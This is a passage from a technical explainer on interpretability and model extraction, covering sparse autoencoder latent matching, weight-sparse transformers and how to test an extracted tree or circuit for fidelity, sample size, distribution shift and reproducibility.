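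Each latent is represented by the tokens that activate it most strongly, weighted by its activation on each. Each token is represented by the network's activation vectors from all layers joined together, so latents from different layers can be compared. The distance between two latents is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of weighted points into the other. For example, if one latent has half its weight at 0 and half at 2 on a line, and another has all its weight at 1, each half must move a distance of 1, so the distance is 1. Comparing only their averages would give a distance of 0, because both averages are 1. A clustering algorithm then groups latents that are close together.

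Cao and colleagues prove that multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same number doesn't change the distances. They also prove that matching finds a latent's true closest counterpart in another layer if the gap between the best and second-best candidates is more than twice the largest estimation error.

The distance, however, ignores how latents affect the model's output, which matters for circuits. Two latents might respond to similar text even though one promotes a word that the other suppresses. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that establishing a directed circuit also requires testing the proposed effects on later nodes.

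The weights can provide some of this information without running any text through the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplies a latent's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings to find which tokens activate it, and its decoder vector by the output weights to find which tokens it promotes. The paper calls a latent semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

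The output criterion classified an average of 24% of latents as semantic in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so we shouldn't treat them as counts of meaningful latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output scores identified almost no semantic latents in the first layers but more than half in the last, while the input scores showed the reverse.

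To test the output scores, Liu and Deng removed semantic latents from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that strongly activated those latents. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the predicted token's score more than removing a non-semantic latent of similar strength. They also measured how a latent affects the queries and keys of the next attention layer, which could fill part of the gap in attribution graphs. However, this measurement covers only that one layer, and the attention weights still depend on the prompt.

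### Training for few connections

Researchers can also train networks that are easier to untangle than ordinary ones. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would then be connected to about two of them, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. They also limited the nonzero activations at each site to about one in four, a much larger share than the 3% in T5-Base.

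They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. Nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, or points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and edges are nonzero weights. They fixed all other nodes at their average over the whole training distribution. This is a stricter test than the one Marks and colleagues use, which takes averages over the task's data, because those averages can contain information shared by every example of the task.

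On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. The simplest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type.

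A circuit like this is a small stand-alone model for its task, since the nodes outside it are held constant. But its nodes have other connections in the full network. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges in total, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think they could have understood this circuit without knowing the task, but they doubt this for their two other examples.

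One of those circuits counts open brackets to decide whether a list is nested. It averages a bracket signal over the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. If the signal is 1 for each open bracket, a nested list with two brackets in eight tokens gives 0.25, and a flat list with one gives 0.125. A threshold of 0.18 separates them, but a nested list with two brackets in 16 tokens also gives 0.125, so the circuit classifies it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and found it in the full sparse model. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good score on the original task.

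Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar capability. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse, though widening the model improves this trade-off. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their circuits interpretable. Interpreting one circuit took a researcher about a day of work, even for tasks chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

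### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model trained from scratch can't replace an existing network. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's own activations. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixtures of the two models, which switch from one to the other at a bridge.

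In one test, researchers changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and applied the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply, even though the string had started with a double quote. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

Of these methods, this is the closest to distillation into a simpler kind of network, because its training objective includes the dense model's behaviour. But the two tests used small four-layer models and signals the researchers had picked by hand. The results show that some changes carry over between the two models, but not that both use the same circuit. To reduce the compute needed for larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception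 or refusal.

### Splitting the weights instead

Another way to use sparsity is to split a trained network's weights into a sum of simple components, aiming for the output on each input to depend on only a few of them. Gao and colleagues cite two such methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition by Braun and colleagues and stochastic parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues.

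A small example shows how this differs from weight sparsity. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has no zeros, but it is the sum of one component with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). We can leave out the second component on the input (3, 3) and the first on (3, −3), because each outputs zero there. Each of these inputs needs only one component, even though both of its entries are nonzero.

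If the components of a real network were equally simple, they would describe its computation directly, without a separately trained transcoder. The components used for a given kind of input would then form a circuit. A matrix can be written as a sum in many ways, so, as with SAE latents, the decomposition would have to reflect the network's structure rather than the training objective.

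## Checking an extracted model against the original

Extraction can produce a tree, a classifier on a few latents or a circuit. To check whether it worked, we can measure how often the extracted model gives the true label (accuracy), how often it agrees with the original network (fidelity), how large it is, and whether it goes through the same steps as the network. A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

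### Accuracy, fidelity, size and steps

The counts in this table are invented. A source model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two trees extracted from it answer the same questions.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Source and tree both right | 820 | 860 |
| Only the source right | 80 | 40 |
| Only the tree right | 80 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Accuracy of the tree | 90% | 86% |
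| Fidelity to the source | 84% | 96% |

Tree A is as accurate as the network, so it may be the better choice for answering the questions. Tree B is better for studying the network because it reproduces all 100 of the network's mistakes.

Two models will agree on some inputs just because both are often right. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, point out that a model with 95% accuracy must agree with one with 75% accuracy on at least 70% of inputs, even if the two are unrelated. They therefore recommend distilling a second replacement as a control, by the same procedure but from an independently trained source model. If the control agrees with the first source model about as often as the first replacement does, the first replacement's agreement doesn't come from copying.

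Copying can fail even when an exact copy is possible. Stanton and colleagues trained networks to imitate others with the same architecture. On handwritten digits, the two networks' predictions matched more than 99% of the time. Agreement was far lower on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, largely because training didn't find weights that matched the source model even on the data used for distillation. Low fidelity is therefore weak evidence that no model of the chosen type could copy the source well. With little distillation data, the imitator was more accurate than its source, so their predictions must have differed.

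We can't infer fidelity from accuracy in language models either. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between the two. Measured fidelity also depends on whether we compare single tokens or complete responses. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses because agreement on the next token is only a local measure. If two models have an independent 99% chance of agreeing on each token, they produce the same 100-token response only 37% of the time.

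Size should cover everything needed to run the extracted model, including the encoder and lower layers that a classifier on latents depends on.

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that two models use the same steps. The sparse network for the parity of 20 bits adds up the bits and compares the total with a list of values, while a chain of XOR gates processes one bit at a time. They agree on every input, but only the chain computes the parity of the first ten bits along the way. To test whether the network uses a step of the extracted model, we can edit that step inside the network, as with latents, and see whether the output changes as the extracted model predicts.

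### Testing on fresh inputs

Fidelity is cheap to test because the source model supplies the labels. Suppose a fixed extracted model disagrees with the source on a share ε of inputs. The probability of seeing no disagreement on n independent inputs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This equals δ when ε = ln(1/δ)/n. So if the models agree on all n inputs, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the error is below

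ln(1/δ) / n.

For δ = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so if the extracted model agrees with the original on all 300 test inputs, we can claim under 1% error with 95% confidence. If they disagree on one input, we need about 470 inputs to make the same claim. When fidelity is clearly below 100%, we estimate it instead. For example, 960 agreements in 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 96%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points.

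We must test the extracted model on inputs that we didn't use to build or choose it. A lookup table that stores the original's outputs for 300 inputs and returns 0 for all others matches the original on those 300, but may be useless elsewhere. Choosing between models by their test results causes the same problem less visibly. A tree that is wrong on 2% of inputs matches the original on all 300 test inputs with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If we try 1,000 such trees with independent errors, there is about a 90% chance that at least one matches on all 300.

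We can correct for the search by dividing δ by the number of candidates N, which raises the requirement to ln(N/δ)/ε inputs, or about 990 for 1,000 candidates. The requirement grows with the logarithm of N, so searching through all trees of depth 5 on 100 bits, of which there are at most 100³¹ × 2³², requires only about 17,000 inputs.

If someone repairs the tree after looking at where it disagrees with the original model on a sample, the repaired tree needs a new test sample. The inputs must also be independent, so 300 tokens from one article don't count as 300 separate tests.

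### How many inputs an extraction needs

Boix-Adserà's bound for finding a model, about log(1/δ)/ε inputs, has the same form as the bound for testing one. The bound for finding a model assumes that the target class contains arbitrarily good approximations of the original.

This example shows why so few inputs are enough. Suppose the source model outputs 0 on every whole number, and the target model gᵢ outputs 1 on numbers above i and 0 on the rest. No target model is exact, but a large enough i gives any accuracy short of 100%. We draw 300 numbers from the input distribution and set i to the largest. Then gᵢ is wrong on more than 1% of the distribution only if all 300 draws missed that part, which has a probability of at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. We already know the source model, so we only need the sample to estimate how far the distribution extends.

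The general proof uses a similar procedure. It arranges the possible inputs in a sequence of growing finite sets, takes the smallest set that contains the sample, and outputs a target model that matches the source on that whole set. The proof gives no efficient way to find that model.

The condition also requires the target class to stay fixed as ε shrinks, so the theorem doesn't cover using larger trees to get higher fidelity. If there are finitely many possible inputs, as with strings of 100 bits, a fixed class contains arbitrarily good approximations of a source model only if it contains an exact equivalent.

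A network trained on real data may well have no small exact equivalent. We then want the best approximation available, which is the agnostic version of distillation, and the number of inputs needed can grow with the number of possible inputs. Boix-Adserà proves this with a source model that always outputs 0 and with inputs arranged in m pairs. Each target model outputs 1 on one member of every pair, and so is wrong there. The best one is wrong on the rarer member of each pair, so the algorithm has to learn which member is rarer in almost every pair. This takes at least m/(20,000ε²) samples. For 20-bit inputs and ε = 0.01, that is about 262,000, and each further bit doubles it. (The theorem states this for failure probabilities up to ½, but the printed proof covers only those below 1/70.)

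The VC dimension of a class of models is the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. It determines roughly how many labelled examples are needed for learning. Boix-Adserà derives an upper bound on the number of samples needed for agnostic distillation from a related quantity, which excludes any target model whose errors include all the errors of another. But this quantity can be infinite even when distillation needs no samples. Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to him that agnostic distillation is equivalent to a known learning problem, for which no analogue of the VC dimension can characterise the number of samples needed.

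If a network has no exact simple equivalent, we can limit the target class in advance, for example to trees of depth 5 on 100 bits. By a standard calculation, about 3.4 million inputs are then enough for us to be 95% sure that the tree with the fewest disagreements on the sample is within one percentage point of the best tree in the class. A network can label that many inputs, but finding the tree may take too long. We can still easily test whatever tree we do find, because 1,000 fresh inputs are enough to estimate its fidelity to within a few points, though not to determine whether a better tree exists.

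### Rare inputs and shifted distributions

The extracted model may disagree with the original on only one kind of input, as it did on the algebra texts in the absorption example. If that kind is rare, a random test may miss the problem. Suppose an extracted tree fails on French texts, which make up 1% of the total. A random sample of 300 texts contains about three French ones, too few to measure the tree's error rate on French reliably. Testing 300 French texts separately would reveal the failure. An input type that occurs once in 100,000 texts has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300, so someone has to think of it and write examples.

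The test result also applies only to the distribution the test inputs came from. If a new distribution makes no input more than r times as likely as before, the error grows by at most a factor of r. For r = 4, an error of 1% becomes at most 4%. This limit doesn't hold if the new distribution includes inputs that had zero probability under the old one. PAC-distillation uses the same distribution for extraction and testing, and Boix-Adserà leaves open how to extend the theory to changes in distribution.

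*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem in small transformers that predict closing brackets. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To simplify the model, the researchers projected the vectors that determine the second layer's attention onto a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model often differed from it.

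A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, the predictions matched the original's except on strings nested more deeply than in training. The original was right about 75% of the time on those strings, and the simplified model did slightly better, so using it to predict the original's behaviour would overestimate the original's accuracy. Simplified versions of models trained to complete Java code were again less faithful on other programming languages. The original can label inputs that differ from the training data as easily as ordinary ones, so we can test for this failure whenever we can guess what the new inputs will look like.

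### Extractions that change from run to run

Two extraction runs on the same network can produce different trees, and measuring fidelity won't detect this. If both trees have a fidelity of 99%, they agree with each other on at least 98% of inputs, but they may test different variables in a different order. We have to repeat the extraction with new samples and compare the trees to see whether they differ.

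In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) extracted a decision tree 100 times from a fixed random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote). Each run used a new artificial sample of 1,000 inputs and returned a tree of depth at most 3. They counted two trees as the same if both tested the same variables in the same places. The most common tree appeared in only 11% of runs on data about breast cancer cells, and in 44% of runs on data from mammograms.

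They then used a statistical test to decide when the sample was large enough. If the best tree beats a competitor by an average loss of d per input, and the difference has variance σ², another sample of the same size is likely to favour the same tree once

n > 2z²σ²/d²,

where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a different choice. Suppose two trees disagree with the source on 2.0% and 2.2% of inputs, and never on the same ones. Then d = 0.002, σ² is about 0.042, and n must be about 57,000. If the figures are 2.00% and 2.02%, n rises to more than five million. With sample sizes chosen by this test, up to a limit of 100,000, the most common tree appeared in 94% of runs on the cancer data and in all runs on the mammogram data.

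The instability seems to come from features that carry almost the same information. In the cancer data, the most common tree starts with the radius of the cell nucleus, and another starts with its perimeter. When two trees compute exactly the same function, no sample can tell them apart. A fixed rule for breaking ties would make the result repeatable, but it wouldn't make the chosen tree any closer to the network's own steps.

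*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) points out that whether an extracted tree's instability matters depends on what the tree is for. If the tree replaces the source model, the path through it explains each new decision, even if chance partly determined the tree's structure. If the tree is supposed to explain the source model, the extraction should be reproducible. The paper's method tests each split separately, because a different choice near the root changes everything below it. In the later comparison, the method still didn't produce a stable tree on the cancer data.

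### What a close match implies about the original

We can use fidelity to transfer claims about the extracted model's outputs to the original network. If an extracted tree is wrong on 5% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 1%, the network is wrong on at most 6%. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this argument to improve generalization bounds. These bounds are guarantees about a model's error on new data, calculated from its training error and its complexity.

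Bounds on the gap between training and test error are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. For the image classifiers that Hsu and colleagues trained, standard methods gave bounds of about 10¹⁵, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Distilling the networks into simpler ones lowered the bounds by a factor of about 10¹⁰ and hardly changed the test error. The resulting bounds of around 10⁵ are still too large to be useful, so the improvement is mainly a sign that the original networks were simpler than they looked.

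Hsu and colleagues prove that the original network's error is at most the error bound for its distilled version, plus a term for the difference between their outputs. Measuring this difference requires no labels, so they can use any number of artificial inputs. The difference is multiplied by a factor that is larger if real inputs are much more common than artificial ones in some region. They describe a way of generating inputs for which this factor approaches 4 as the training set grows, but the convergence is extremely slow in high dimensions. For images with 784 pixels and a training set of n examples, the excess over 4 shrinks at best like n^(−1/786), which is still 0.99 at n = 60,000.

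The same argument can give a useful bound if the extracted model is a small tree. Suppose a tree of depth 5 on 100 bits is wrong on 3% of 50,000 training examples. A bound that covers all trees of that size limits its error on new data to at most about 7.1%, with 95% confidence. If the tree also agrees with the network on all 300 of a fresh set of unlabelled inputs, the network's error is at most about 8.1%, with 90% confidence overall. This bound doesn't depend on how many weights the network has. It is useful mainly when new labels are hard to get, because with fresh labelled examples we could measure the network's error directly.

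Distillation can also reveal random training labels that counting active neurons misses. Li and colleagues found sparse activations even in transformers trained on random labels. Hsu and colleagues distilled networks trained on partly random labels and measured how far the correct class outscored the others, relative to the distilled network's complexity. Randomizing just 25% of the labels sharply reduced this margin.
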